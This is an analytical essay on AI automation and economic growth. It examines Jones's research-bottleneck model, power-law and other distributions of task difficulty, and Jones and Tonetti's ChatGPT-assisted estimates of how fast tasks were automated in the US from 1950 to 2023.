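The calculation also assumes that λ applies to every machine in the laboratory, including those that AI may not improve. Much of the spending that statistics classify as machine spending is on buildings and materials. Jones considers a case in which AI performs only half of the non-labour tasks and people keep all of theirs. Infinitely productive AI then speeds research up by 44%, compared with 125% if it performs all the non-labour tasks.

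He does not combine this case with the automation of human tasks, but his formulas allow it. If the other half of the machine tasks never improve, AI has to take over about 78% of human research tasks, instead of 53%, before a tenfold speed-up becomes possible. Even with infinitely productive AI, the wait doubles from 8 years to 16 if the unautomated share of human tasks falls by 9% a year, and from 44 years to 88 if it falls by 1.7%. These figures are probably more accurate for a field that relies on particle accelerators or animal trials.

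The choice of σ matters about as much. With Jones's other inputs unchanged, the share of tasks that AI must automate is about 30% at σ = ⅔, 53% at ½ and 70% at 0.3. If 9% of the remaining tasks are automated each year and the machines doing them improve very fast, a tenfold acceleration takes about 4 years at σ = ⅔ and about 13 at 0.3.

### How strong the bottlenecks in research are

Jones relies on estimates of σ from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. The estimates are all below 1, with a median of about ½. Jones and Ahmadpoor used a production function like the one in Jones's AI model and observed how research results in each field varied with the people who did the work.

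The consistency across fields is good evidence that people on a research team are hard to substitute for one another, but weaker evidence that tasks are. Tasks may be even harder to substitute, since a strong colleague can sometimes cover for a weak one but a good statistical program can't make up for a missing experiment. The true σ between tasks would then be lower. On the other hand, a team that knows a task will soon be automated can redesign the project around it, which would make σ higher.

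Under Amdahl's law, the speed of a computing system is by definition the weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts, because the total time is the sum of the times the parts take. The harmonic mean corresponds to a σ of ½. A research project works the same way if its steps must be done in order and nobody can move resources between them.

Jones's other evidence comes from history. Statistical software can run a regression with a million observations in seconds, and he estimates that the same calculation by hand would take his entire life. Data analysis is a large part of economists' work, yet economics doesn't seem to have advanced ten times as fast since the software arrived. Astronomers and biologists still have plenty of unsolved problems, despite telescopes and microscopes.

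These comparisons are consistent with a low σ but can't establish one. Jones concedes that nobody has a good measure of progress in economics. The comparison with a lifetime of manual calculation also exaggerates the benefit of computers, because economists without them would have run smaller regressions. If the questions were getting harder at the same time, a real speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

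According to Jones, Bronwyn Hall's (2025) published comment on the paper examines how computing radically advanced key tasks in particle physics while people continued to do a large share of the important ones. He also cites her discussion for the point that new tools may create new tasks for people. This possibility is a bigger problem for Barak's claim than a low σ, because even with σ at ½, research speeds up enormously if ρ keeps falling. But if each generation of instruments brings new human work, ρ may hardly fall however good the machines become, and the speed-up in Jones's example is then limited to about 2.25.

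Prospects are better in fields where all the work is done on a computer. In his talk, Jones says AI may have its biggest effects in areas such as coding and the development of algorithms, including machine-learning algorithms, because they require no wet-lab experiments. The automation rate in research may therefore differ widely between fields, so no single row of the table is likely to fit them all.

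### Ideas get harder to find

Even if a research budget could do ten times as much, progress would not stay ten times as fast for long. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, they found that effort had risen substantially while research productivity, the progress each researcher achieves, had fallen sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

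*The great productivity stagnation*, by Warsh, quotes their finding that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years. That is a fall of about 5.3% a year, so research effort has had to grow at about the same rate to keep growth constant.

In Jones's model, a single parameter, β, governs how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. Each 1% rise in productivity reduces research productivity by β%. Jones puts the growth of total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) at 1.8% a year since the industrial revolution. Dividing 5.3 by 1.8 gives a β of about 3.

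With that value, a one-time speed-up fades quickly. Suppose AI makes every research dollar ten times as effective overnight, and research effort then continues to grow at its old pace. Productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 18% a year, halves in a little over two years, and is down to about 3.8% after ten. Productivity ends up a little over twice as high as it would have been without AI.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) appear more optimistic in their review of generative AI and productivity. They argue that "inventions in the method of invention", which make research more efficient, have long-lasting effects on productivity growth, unlike innovations whose effect fades once everyone has adopted them. The two views are compatible, because growth in the example above is still about a fifth above its old rate after 30 years, and a research tool that keeps improving would have a longer-lasting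 effect than one that improves only once.

To keep progress fast, then, research has to become more efficient every year. Once machines are nearly free, the speed-up in Jones's formula is proportional to (1/ρ)^(1/(1−σ)), so efficiency grows at x/(1−σ), the same expression as for effective labour in the growth models. Progress is steady when this growth exactly offsets the rising difficulty of ideas. With a constant research budget, that gives

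sustained progress = x / ((1 − σ) × β)

At σ = ½ and β = 3, growth of 20% a year requires x = 30%, which would halve the human share of research tasks every 2.3 years. Growth of 7% requires x to be about 10%. Both values of x are three times what the same growth requires when machines automate production directly. If research effort keeps growing at 5.3% a year, the x needed for 20% growth falls only slightly, to about 27%.

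This changes how to read the years in the earlier table. In Barak's slower case, research becomes ten times as efficient after eight years, but ideas get harder to find over the same period. If the outcome is productivity across the economy, and research effort grows as before, productivity growth is only about 7% a year in year eight and levels off near 8%, never reaching ten times its old rate. Barak mentions that the growing difficulty of finding ideas could slow his timetable, but with a β of 3 it also determines whether the acceleration lasts.

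The value of 3 for β may well be too low. Machines were already taking over research tasks during the decades that Bloom and colleagues studied, yet research productivity still fell. With σ = ½ and very productive machines, automation at 1.7% a year could have raised research efficiency by at most 3.4% a year. If it did raise efficiency by that much, the underlying β is closer to 5, and growth of 20% would require an x of nearly 50%. None of these figures account for faster research speeding up automation, which could raise x over time.

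Smaller accelerations are much easier to sustain. Jones suggests the term "economically meaningful AI" for a speed-up of, say, 1.2 or 1.5 times. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would be 50 times today's level after 150 years. At σ = ½ and β = 3, this faster growth would require x in research to be about 1.2 percentage points above its past rate.

### From fast fields to a fast economy

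All these figures come from models in which the whole economy has a single research process. In reality, each field improves its own products, and the economy combines the results. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck" because slow tasks hold back each field, and slow fields then hold back the economy through Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose that productivity grows by 18% a year in half of the economy, measured by spending, and by 1.8% in the other half, and that the elasticity of substitution between the halves (σ) is ½. Overall growth begins at 9.9% a year. As the fast half gets cheaper, its share of spending falls to about 17% after 20 years, and overall growth falls to 4.5%. After 50 years overall growth is about 2%, even though productivity in the fast half still grows by 18% a year.

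AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, illustrates the same problem within medicine. If the outcome is the shape of a protein, AlphaFold has automated most of the work. If the outcome is a new cancer drug, researchers still have to find a compound that disrupts the disease without serious side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. If the outcome is a longer life, a better cancer drug helps only until something else in the body fails, because health depends on many organs. Jones doesn't expect AlphaFold to speed up the discovery of cancer drugs tenfold.

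Jones compares computing with the rest of the economy as evidence that the second bottleneck is strong. By his figures, the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10^17 in five decades, while total factor productivity has roughly tripled. The computing figure looks too high, since Aghion and colleagues give 10^11 for the whole period since the Second World War, but even that increase is far larger than the rise in productivity.

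This evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because computers receive only about 3% of US business income. At that share, a 10^11-fold gain in computing would only about double output, even if σ were 1 and there were no hard limit. The fall in computers' share of income since the late 1990s is better evidence that σ is below 1.

AI may speed up some of the slow sectors that earlier machines could not. Jones points out that services such as medical diagnosis, legal work and transport make up much of a modern economy and depend heavily on cognitive work, so AI might make them much cheaper. That would ease the second bottleneck, but only if the improvement were broad. In this model, x would have to stay near 30% in almost every important field of research for the economy to sustain growth of 20% a year, including fields that depend on laboratories, clinical trials and building sites.

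## Task difficulty: when longer AI tasks mean fewer human tasks

How quickly a growing time horizon shrinks the human share depends on how much work lies just beyond AI's reach.

In a post on Windows on Theory, Barak assumes that the fraction of tasks that take a person longer than T is proportional to 1/T. If AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, each doubling of the horizon halves the share of tasks left to humans. If the horizon doubles every six months, this gives his fast scenario, in which AI goes from doing half of an industry's tasks to doing 97% in two years.

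### How the tail of long tasks sets x

The 1/T rule is one case of a power law, in which the fraction of tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−a). A smaller a means a fatter tail, with more very long tasks. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the human share by 2^(−a), so

halving time of the human share = doubling time of the horizon / a

Under any power law, the human share therefore falls exponentially as the horizon grows exponentially, and the exponent a determines how fast it falls. The table assumes that the horizon doubles every six months. Its last column also assumes that the shortest tasks take one minute and that a working year has 2,000 hours.

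| a | Automation rate (x) | Halving time of the human share | Tasks that take a person over a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 6 months | 0.0008% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 year | 0.3% |
| 0.15 | 0.21 | 3.3 years | 17% |
| 0.07 | 0.095 | 7 years | 45% |
| 0.012 | 0.017 | 41 years | 87% |

Three of these rows match numbers in Barak's post. His fast scenario has an a of 1, and his slower one, with 9% of remaining tasks automated each year, has an a of about 0.07. He also treats AI as a growing population of workers whose quality, defined as one divided by the share of tasks not yet automated, doubles every year. That share therefore halves every year, which requires an a of 0.5. The row for 0.15 gives the x that 30% growth requires at σ = 0.3, and the bottom row gives Jones and Tonetti's estimate for the past.

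Judging by the last column, task length alone is unlikely to explain the slow scenarios. If length were the only thing that made tasks hard for AI, an x of 9.5% would mean that almost half of all tasks take a person more than a year, and very few jobs look like that. So if horizons keep doubling twice a year and the human share still falls slowly, the remaining tasks are probably hard for AI in some other way, or firms are slow to hand them over.

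Errors in the level of the horizon matter less than errors in a. Barak cites a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at a 50% success rate, but only 26 minutes at 80%. That gap is about 2.4 doublings, so requiring 80% success would delay automation by 14 months but leave x unchanged. He thinks real work, which is messier than benchmark tasks, may also reduce the horizon by a constant factor. If that factor grew over time, x would be lower.

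The tail could also be thinner than a power law. Barak compares the logarithm of a task's length to a chess rating and notes that chess players' ratings are roughly normally distributed. If the logarithms of task lengths were too, lengths would follow a lognormal distribution and the human share would fall faster than exponentially. Suppose that half of all tasks take more than an hour and 16% take more than eight hours. Starting from a one-hour horizon, the first three doublings reduce the human share from 50% to 16%, the next three to 2.3%, and three more to about 0.1%. Under this distribution, x is only about 4% a year when the horizon is one minute but 53% when it reaches an hour, so a slow start would be weak evidence about later rates.

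Variation in a across tasks has the opposite effect. Suppose half of tasks have an a of 1 and the other half an a of 0.1. At first x is 76% a year. Three years later, AI has automated nearly all of the easier half, people still do 34% of all tasks, and x has dropped to 17%, on its way to 14%. The group with the fattest tail eventually determines x for the whole economy, so an exponential fall measured in software need not occur in other kinds of work.

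### Counting tasks or counting hours

Under the 1/T rule, long tasks make up a much larger share of working hours than of tasks. There are half as many tasks between two and four minutes long as between one and two, but they take twice as long on average, so both groups contain the same number of working hours. The same is true at every doubling of task length. There are about 17 doublings from one minute to a working year, so each contains about 6% of all hours.

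| Time horizon | Tasks left for people | Working hours left for people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 50% | 94% |
| 32 minutes | 3% | 70% |
| 8 hours | 0.2% | 47% |
| 40 hours | 0.04% | 33% |
| 2,000 hours | 0% | 0% |

The human share of hours falls linearly, by about 6 percentage points per doubling, and reaches zero after 17 doublings. Over Barak's two years, the automated share of tasks rises from 50% to 97%, and people's working hours would fall from 94% to 70% of the original total.

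Growth models need unautomated work measured as a share of hours. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, people spread evenly over the human tasks, so 1% of those tasks always takes 1% of working time. Barak's limit of 1/ρ also uses the share of hours. He explains it with a worker who can do ten times as much once machines take over the tasks that used to fill 90% of the day. He therefore derives the halving time from the share of tasks but growth from the share of hours. Where wages differ, pay is a better weight than hours, because it reflects what the work is worth.

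For human hours to halve each time the horizon doubles, the fraction of tasks longer than T has to fall as 1/T², much faster than Barak assumed. If it falls more slowly than he assumed, most working time is in the longest tasks. If a is 0.5 and task lengths again run from one minute to a working year, an AI that can do any task that takes a person up to a day still leaves 94% of working hours to people.

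If the share falls linearly, x equals one divided by the number of years left, so it rises as the share approaches zero. With a doubling every six months, 17 doublings take eight and a half years, so x starts at about 12% and passes 21% in less than four years. At σ = 0.3, that is enough for growth of 30% a year if the economy can build machines fast enough.

All of this depends on where one task ends and the next begins. Barak suspects that horizons are not very meaningful beyond some length, because people divide long work into pieces that fit a day, a week or a quarter. He believes that even Andrew Wiles's seven-year proof of Fermat's Last Theorem broke down into intermediate results. If no indivisible task took more than a working month, the hours left to automate would run out after about 13 doublings instead of 17. But someone has to divide the work and put the pieces together, and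 that may itself be a long task.

### Work that is hard for other reasons

Drawing blood takes a few minutes and a judge can pass sentence in less, so a longer time horizon does not help AI with either. Barak points out that nobody knows whether the trend in time horizons extends to physical work. He knows of no data on the question, but he sees no fundamental reason for robots to progress much more slowly. He adds that manufacturing enough robots could remain a bottleneck.

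Suppose that 20% of work, measured in hours, stays human for such reasons, while the other 80% halves with each doubling of the horizon. The human share falls from 100% to 60%, 40%, 30% and 25%, then levels off just above 20%. After two and a half years, x has fallen from 111% a year to 15%, and it roughly halves every six months after that. If some share of work stayed human permanently, growth would eventually be limited to the rate at which people get better at that work.

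How long the floor lasts depends on why it exists. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that a society chooses to keep human, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. They expect some of these choices to come under pressure. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer, leaving decisions to error-prone people would be harder to defend, and a sufficiently good robot might be hard to tell from a person.

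Cost is a weaker barrier. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines can do a task at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth using. This doesn't apply to services people buy because a human provides them. Trammell and Korinek's examples include childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, along with human oversight of AI.

However, such work may survive without limiting output. People still spend money on horses and sailboats, as Trammell and Korinek note, but horses no longer limit how fast goods travel. A remaining human task limits output only if it is essential. Human oversight could well be essential, since other work may have to wait for it, but a preference for human musicians would not slow a factory.

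### Difficulty measured in computing power

Formal models of AI automation usually measure a task's difficulty by the computing power a machine needs to do it. Korinek and Suh define it as the number of basic arithmetic operations required. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very few, while walking over uneven ground takes many, although people find it effortless. They apply this measure to very small units of work. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' faces and grading. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain difficulty at any given time, and that threshold rises exponentially.

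Korinek and Suh then compare different distributions of difficulty. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, difficulty has no upper limit and follows a power law, which is Barak's assumption with difficulty measured in computing instead of working time. They set x at 1% a year and σ at ½, and output grows by about 2% a year. The distribution's tail is so fat that if the threshold follows Moore's law and doubles every two years, each doubling removes only 2% of the remaining human tasks.

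Their other main case starts from the human brain's finite computing capacity, which suggests a limit on how difficult a task people can do. The human share then falls linearly from 39% to zero, over 20 years in one scenario and 5 in the other. By the rule for linear falls, x begins at 5% or 20% a year, respectively, and keeps rising. Both scenarios end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can, and growth settles at 18% a year.

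The two dates came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Korinek and Suh chose distributions that would produce those dates, so their scenarios show what follows from Hinton's estimate but are not independent evidence for it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, identifies the distribution of task difficulty as the key difference between them.

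The 18% growth rate depends more on saving than on automation. Korinek and Suh let households choose how much to invest, and with their parameters households end up investing 56% of output. At that rate, Jones and Tonetti's figures for machine productivity and depreciation would give about 19% growth under full automation, compared with 3.6% when the economy invests 20%. In Korinek and Suh's model, an x of 9% is enough to reach 18% growth, and a higher x doesn't raise long-run growth because capital has become the limit.

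A fourth scenario combines the two distributions. AI automates a large block of work within a few years, but some harder tasks take much longer, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse while capital is still scarce and start to recover around year nine. Output then grows more slowly, at a pace set by how fast the remaining tasks are automated. Korinek and Suh also model a case where AI automates research as well as production, and output becomes infinite in finite time, shortly after year ten in their illustration. But if a scarce resource such as minerals receives 10% of income, and there is no other technical progress, growth eventually stops, even under the unbounded distribution.

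### Estimates of how far AI has to go

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020, which is close to the weighting growth models need. Cognitive tasks include the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber's judgement of what he sees, but not the physical part.

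The distance is measured in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI for all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one for 20% of them, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He then estimated how quickly developers would cover that distance:

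| Assumptions | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Steady growth in effective compute, no help from AI | 8 |
| More detailed model of investment, still no help from AI | 12 |
| Same model, with AI speeding up research and the economy | 5 |
| Median over many combinations of assumptions | 3 |

Across those combinations, the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Output growth accelerates during the transition, but Davidson gave his main results in years, not as growth rates. He estimated that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

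These years refer to what AI could profitably do after at most a year of adjustment. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a shorter post on the same work, Davidson guessed that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% to over 95% of tasks. Even that slower path implies an average x of about 28% a year, above the 21% that explosive growth requires at σ = 0.3. Automation would have to include physical work too, or physical tasks would become the bottleneck.

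The 10,000-fold distance is the weakest part of the estimate. Davidson called such guesses "weakly informed by evidence from ML and biology". Part of the case for a short distance is that human brains are only modestly larger than chimpanzee brains but much more capable. The case for a long distance is that AI does much better on tasks where training data is plentiful, answers are easy to check and mistakes do little harm, so it may automate the first 20% of tasks long before the rest. Some language benchmarks already seemed to need about 10,000 times less training compute than others, and Davidson expected tasks across the economy to vary more than benchmarks do. He acknowledged that the evidence for a short distance leaves out this variation because it relies on a single scale of intelligence.

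The research institute Epoch AI built on his estimate in *GATE* (2025), a model that links investment in AI to automation and growth. The automated share stays at its starting value until effective compute reaches a threshold, then rises by the same number of percentage points with each doubling of compute until it reaches 100%. With Davidson's distance and a starting share of 20%, each doubling adds 6 points to the automated share. The hours calculation for Barak's rule also gave 6 points per doubling, but this is a coincidence, since that calculation counts doublings in task length.

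If effective compute grows exponentially, the human share of tasks in GATE falls linearly to zero, as in Korinek and Suh's bounded scenarios. It falls faster if economic growth funds ever larger investments in AI. Epoch AI chose the formula because it was simple to work with and notes that the model can accept any other. The growth the model predicts depends on the values users enter in an online simulator, including the compute needed for full automation.

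In GATE, the computing power needed to run a task also rises exponentially with the task's difficulty. Each further step of automation therefore needs more hardware to replace the same number of people. By default, displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks at no cost, which Epoch AI says may give a relatively aggressive estimate of AI's economic impact. The model leaves out new tasks and doesn't distinguish between cognitive and manual work.

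### When data sets the pace

AI may lack data, rather than computing power, for a given task. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy where machines get better at a task by learning from data, and data comes from doing the work. Some data is useful only for the task that produced it, and some also helps with related tasks.

In this model, machines eventually take over every task when σ is below 1. Weak links help bring this about because the economy needs every task, so it keeps performing those with scarce data, and that work generates the missing data. If tasks are easy enough to substitute for one another, the economy can instead concentrate on those with plentiful data, and automation may stop partway.

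The last tasks take a very long time to automate. With a fixed stock of capital, the human share of tasks falls as a power of time, which is slower than any exponential fall. If the share fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, it would halve between years 10 and 20, then halve again by year 40. Its rate of decline would drop from 10% a year at year 10 to 2.5% at year 40. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people keep them because human labor is cheaper. Useful data may also circulate within a few heavily automated industries and reach the others only slowly.

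Farboodi and colleagues get the opposite result for growth once the economy can invest in more capital. Output then becomes infinite in finite time, even if weak links are severe and returns to data diminish steeply. Their model therefore does not support a forecast of slow growth. It does challenge the idea that an exponential trend in AI capability must produce an exponential fall in the human share of tasks, because firms may have too little data or capital to use AI on the remaining tasks.

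### Assumptions in place of estimates

None of these models is based on a measured distribution of task difficulty. Barak assumed his rule, Korinek and Suh worked backwards from Hinton's dates, Davidson relied on analogies, and Farboodi and colleagues derived their result from assumed returns to data. GATE takes one number from observation, the starting share of automated tasks, which Epoch AI sets so that the model's spending on computing matches actual spending. That number determines where the path begins but not its slope.

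Past automation allows a crude estimate of the slope. Jones and Tonetti's x of 1.7% a year coincided with chip performance doubling about every two years, so the human share fell by about 3.3% per doubling. Korinek and Suh cite data showing that the computing power used in leading AI systems has doubled roughly every six months. If each of those doublings also removed 3.3% of the remaining human tasks, x would be about 6.8% a year. At σ = 0.3, that would support growth of nearly 10% a year if capital kept up.

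This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Much of the automation since 1950 came from engines and other machinery that relied little on computers, which suggests 3.3% is too high. But AI can learn tasks that nobody could program earlier computers to do, which suggests it is too low. The computing power used for AI has also grown partly because companies spend more on it each year, and they cannot keep increasing their spending at the same pace indefinitely.

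A better estimate would start from a representative sample of paid work, weighted by pay, and record how long each task takes a person and whether AI can do it to a usable standard. Repeating the test as AI improved would show what proportion of the remaining human share disappears each time the length of tasks AI can do doubles. If that proportion stayed constant, the tail would be a power law. If it rose, that would point to a thinner tail or an upper limit on difficulty, and if it fell, that would point to a floor under the human share.

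## Historical measurement: how fast tasks were automated from 1950 to 2023

The pace of automation before AI is a baseline for judging how unusual a fast fall in the human share of tasks would be. In the March 2026 draft of their paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The human share therefore fell from 67% to 19% over the whole period.

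### A straight line or a curve

Barak described past automation as roughly linear. The next table compares the estimates with two paths that have the same start and end. In one, x is constant at 1.7%, and in the other, the unautomated share falls by the same number of percentage points every year.

| Year | Estimated human share | Exponential path | Linear path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
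| 1975 | 45% | 44% | 51% |
| 2000 | 28% | 28% | 34% |
| 2023 | 19% | 19% | 19% |

The exponential path comes within two percentage points of both intermediate estimates, while the linear path is about six points off each. Between successive dates, the unautomated share fell at an annual rate (x) of 1.6%, 1.9% and 1.7%. Measured in percentage points, automation slowed from 0.9 a year before 1975 to 0.4 a year after 2000. If the pre-1975 pace had continued, all tasks would have been automated around 2026.

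The estimate is that 2% of the tasks people still do are automated each year, which in 2023 was less than 0.4% of all tasks. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, says that 2% of tasks are automated every year, which taken literally would be a linear trend.

If the estimates are right, the share of unautomated tasks has already been falling exponentially, so unprecedented growth would need a higher x. Jones and Tonetti's estimates for individual sectors show how high x has been so far.

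| Sector | Period | Automation rate (x) | Halving time of the human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 41 years |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0% | 35 years |
| Retail | 1987–2017 | 1.6% | 43 years |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| Software and other publishing | 1987–2017 | 3.2% | 22 years |
| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 17 years |

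At σ = 0.3, growth of 7% a year requires an x of 4.9%, and explosive growth requires an x of 21%. Even computer manufacturing, the fastest sector, has an x below 4.9%.

Productivity in computer manufacturing nevertheless grew by 12.8% a year. Jones and Tonetti attribute up to 9.0 percentage points of this to sources other than the advantage of machines over people, such as better products. A single industry can therefore grow very fast while its human share falls slowly. This would be harder for a whole economy, because spending shifts away from industries whose products become cheap.

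### How ChatGPT estimated the shares

Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool in ChatGPT that searches for sources and writes reports, to go through the literature on each sector. They had considered hiring research assistants, but keeping the assistants' judgements consistent would have taken a lot of work.

First, ChatGPT listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector. Each task had to be one that people could in principle do and that the sector needed both in 1950 and today. For motor vehicles, the examples in the instructions were engine assembly, fitting tyres and managing the factory. ChatGPT also had instructions not to neglect tasks that machines have taken over completely, such as exterior painting.

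ChatGPT then estimated how automated each task was at ten-year intervals, with figures such as 10% or 85% for partial automation. The automated share is the simple average across tasks. Jones and Tonetti don't weight tasks by importance, because their model already includes a task's importance in that task's productivity.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) call this their "one heroic measurement" in *Past Automation and Future AI*, the slides for a January talk. They list Google's Gemini as a second check but give no separate results for it. In a draft from the same month, they call the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to calculate margins of error. The instructions for motor vehicles clearly need refining, since they still refer to the fraction of farms that have automated each task.

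Errors in the human share of tasks matter more as that share gets smaller. If people did 24% of tasks in 2023 instead of 19%, x would have averaged only 0.7% a year since 2000. If they did 14%, it would have averaged 3.0%. The same errors have much less effect on the average since 1950, which would be between 1.4% and 2.1%. The long-run average is therefore more reliable than any recent change in it.

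We also can't tell from the data whether x will stay constant. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, the human share eventually falls as a power of time, so x declines. Jones and Tonetti's estimates show no clear decline in x since 1950, but an error of a few points in the 2023 estimate could hide one.

The result also depends on how finely ChatGPT divides the work. In a list of 100 tasks that matches the estimates, people still did 19 in 2023. Splitting each of those 19 into two would lower x from 1.7% to 1.1% without any change in the economy, because the human share would then fall from 72% in 1950 to 32% in 2023.

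Two features of the instructions could also have made the estimates of x too high. A list of tasks that existed in 1950 leaves out newer kinds of work. If people do most of that work, the human share has fallen more slowly than estimated. The reminder to include fully mechanised tasks may also have skewed the lists towards work that machines took over. If the true x was lower, AI would have to speed up automation even more to produce unprecedented growth.

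### Better machines or better workers

Jones and Tonetti combine the automation rate with official data on output, labour, capital and income. In private business, total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. They want to know how much of this growth came from machines improving faster than people.

They first calculate how the effectiveness of labour and capital changed. Output per worker and labour's share of income imply that labour became 2.3% more effective each year. Labour received 65% of income on average and capital 35%. The two rates, weighted by these shares, must add up to 1.2%, so capital must have become about 1% less effective each year.

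Automation can explain this result, which seems strange for a period in which machines improved so much, because it spreads capital over more tasks and concentrates workers on fewer. The economist Alwyn Young found the same pattern in 2025 with a different measure of output. The calculation doesn't use ChatGPT's estimates, so it is separate evidence that automation was spreading, but it doesn't show how fast.

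Jones and Tonetti then remove the effect of concentrating workers on fewer tasks. This adds x/(1−σ) to the growth of labour's effectiveness, or about 2.4% a year when x is 1.7% and σ is 0.3. Subtracting it from 2.3% leaves −0.1%, which they call baseline growth. It includes people getting better at their tasks and every other source of productivity growth except better machines. The rest follows from

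productivity growth = baseline growth + capital share × machine advantage

The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. With productivity growth of 1.2%, baseline growth of −0.1% and a capital share of 35%, it comes to about 3.6 percentage points a year. This is a minimum because, if the other estimates are right, baseline growth was at most −0.1%.

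A baseline near zero implies that people barely improved at their tasks in 73 years, unless something else was holding productivity back. Jones and Tonetti point out that the official data already remove the effect of rising education. They also ask how much better a college graduate today would be than one from 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer. Today's graduate would probably not be much better. But computers now invert matrices, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much people have improved at nursing, teaching and other work they still do.

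### Growth without further automation

The gain from automating a task comes after the switch, as the machine keeps improving, so Jones and Tonetti measure it over decades. They calculate what would have happened if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950.

In this counterfactual, machines and people keep improving at their historical rates, but machines can only do the third of tasks they already did. Those tasks become cheaper, so capital's share of income falls from 35% to almost zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. Machines' rapid improvement then applies to a shrinking part of the economy. Productivity growth would have been at least 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87%.

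Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least 20% of productivity growth in computers, 50% in retail and software, and 57% in motor vehicles. These losses are smaller than those from an earlier freeze, partly because machines have had less time to improve relative to workers.

The experiment supports the "only if" half of Barak's claim, that fast growth requires the human share to keep falling. But the model assumes strong bottlenecks from the start, so the result is more an estimate of their effect than evidence that they exist. It also assumes that machines would have improved as fast without new tasks to take over. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would probably have shifted. Inventors might have worked less on machines, which would make the loss larger, or more on helping people do their remaining tasks, which would make it smaller.

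### If the estimates are wrong

The next table gives Jones and Tonetti's results for private business under other assumptions. The last two columns are minimums.

| Assumption | Baseline growth, at most | Machine advantage | Productivity growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate (σ = 0.3, x = 1.7%) | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
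| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| x half as large | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not given |

Halving x nearly eliminates the machine advantage, leaving only 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti give no freeze result for this case, but 0.1 points on 42% of income adds only 0.04 points to growth each year, so the minimum loss would drop from 87% to less than 4%. The true loss could still be larger, but we could no longer infer that from the data.

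The loss can exceed 100% when baseline growth is negative, meaning productivity would have fallen without further automation. The January draft used σ = 0.5 and reported the 134% loss as its main result. The estimates of x were the same in both drafts, so the change in σ explains the difference. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a July critique, cites a σ of 0.2, so the results may have changed again. The shape of the fall in the human share doesn't depend on σ, because it comes directly from ChatGPT's estimates.

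The accounting also assumes that machines tend to take over tasks that use a lot of labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. For example, machines do long calculations much faster than people, but they are still poor at walking and handling objects, which evolution made people good at. If a task is hard for people, it takes many workers to do enough of it, so automating it frees more labour than automating the average task.

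The pattern is plausible but may not always hold. Nursing and teaching young children, for example, use a lot of labour, and people still do most of that work. If newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average remaining task, the accounting would change as if x were halved, and almost all of the measured machine advantage would disappear. Jones and Tonetti say that future research could test the assumption.

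### Other measures of past automation

In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024), Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu inferred the automated share of tasks from industry data instead of judging individual tasks. They assumed that people's productivity at each task is constant and that all productivity growth comes from automation and better machines. In their theory, growth can stay steady while people still do many tasks. Automation raises capital's share of income and better machines lower it, so the two effects can cancel out.

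The same assumption about workers gives a rough check on ChatGPT's estimate. If people's productivity stayed constant and nothing else made labour more effective, the whole 2.3% annual gain in labour's effectiveness came from concentrating workers on fewer tasks. At σ = 0.3, x would then be 0.7 × 2.3%, or about 1.6% a year, close to ChatGPT's 1.7%. At σ = 0.5, it would be about 1.2%. But if people became 1% more productive each year, x would be only 0.9% at σ = 0.3. So the check supports ChatGPT's estimate only if workers' productivity hardly rose.

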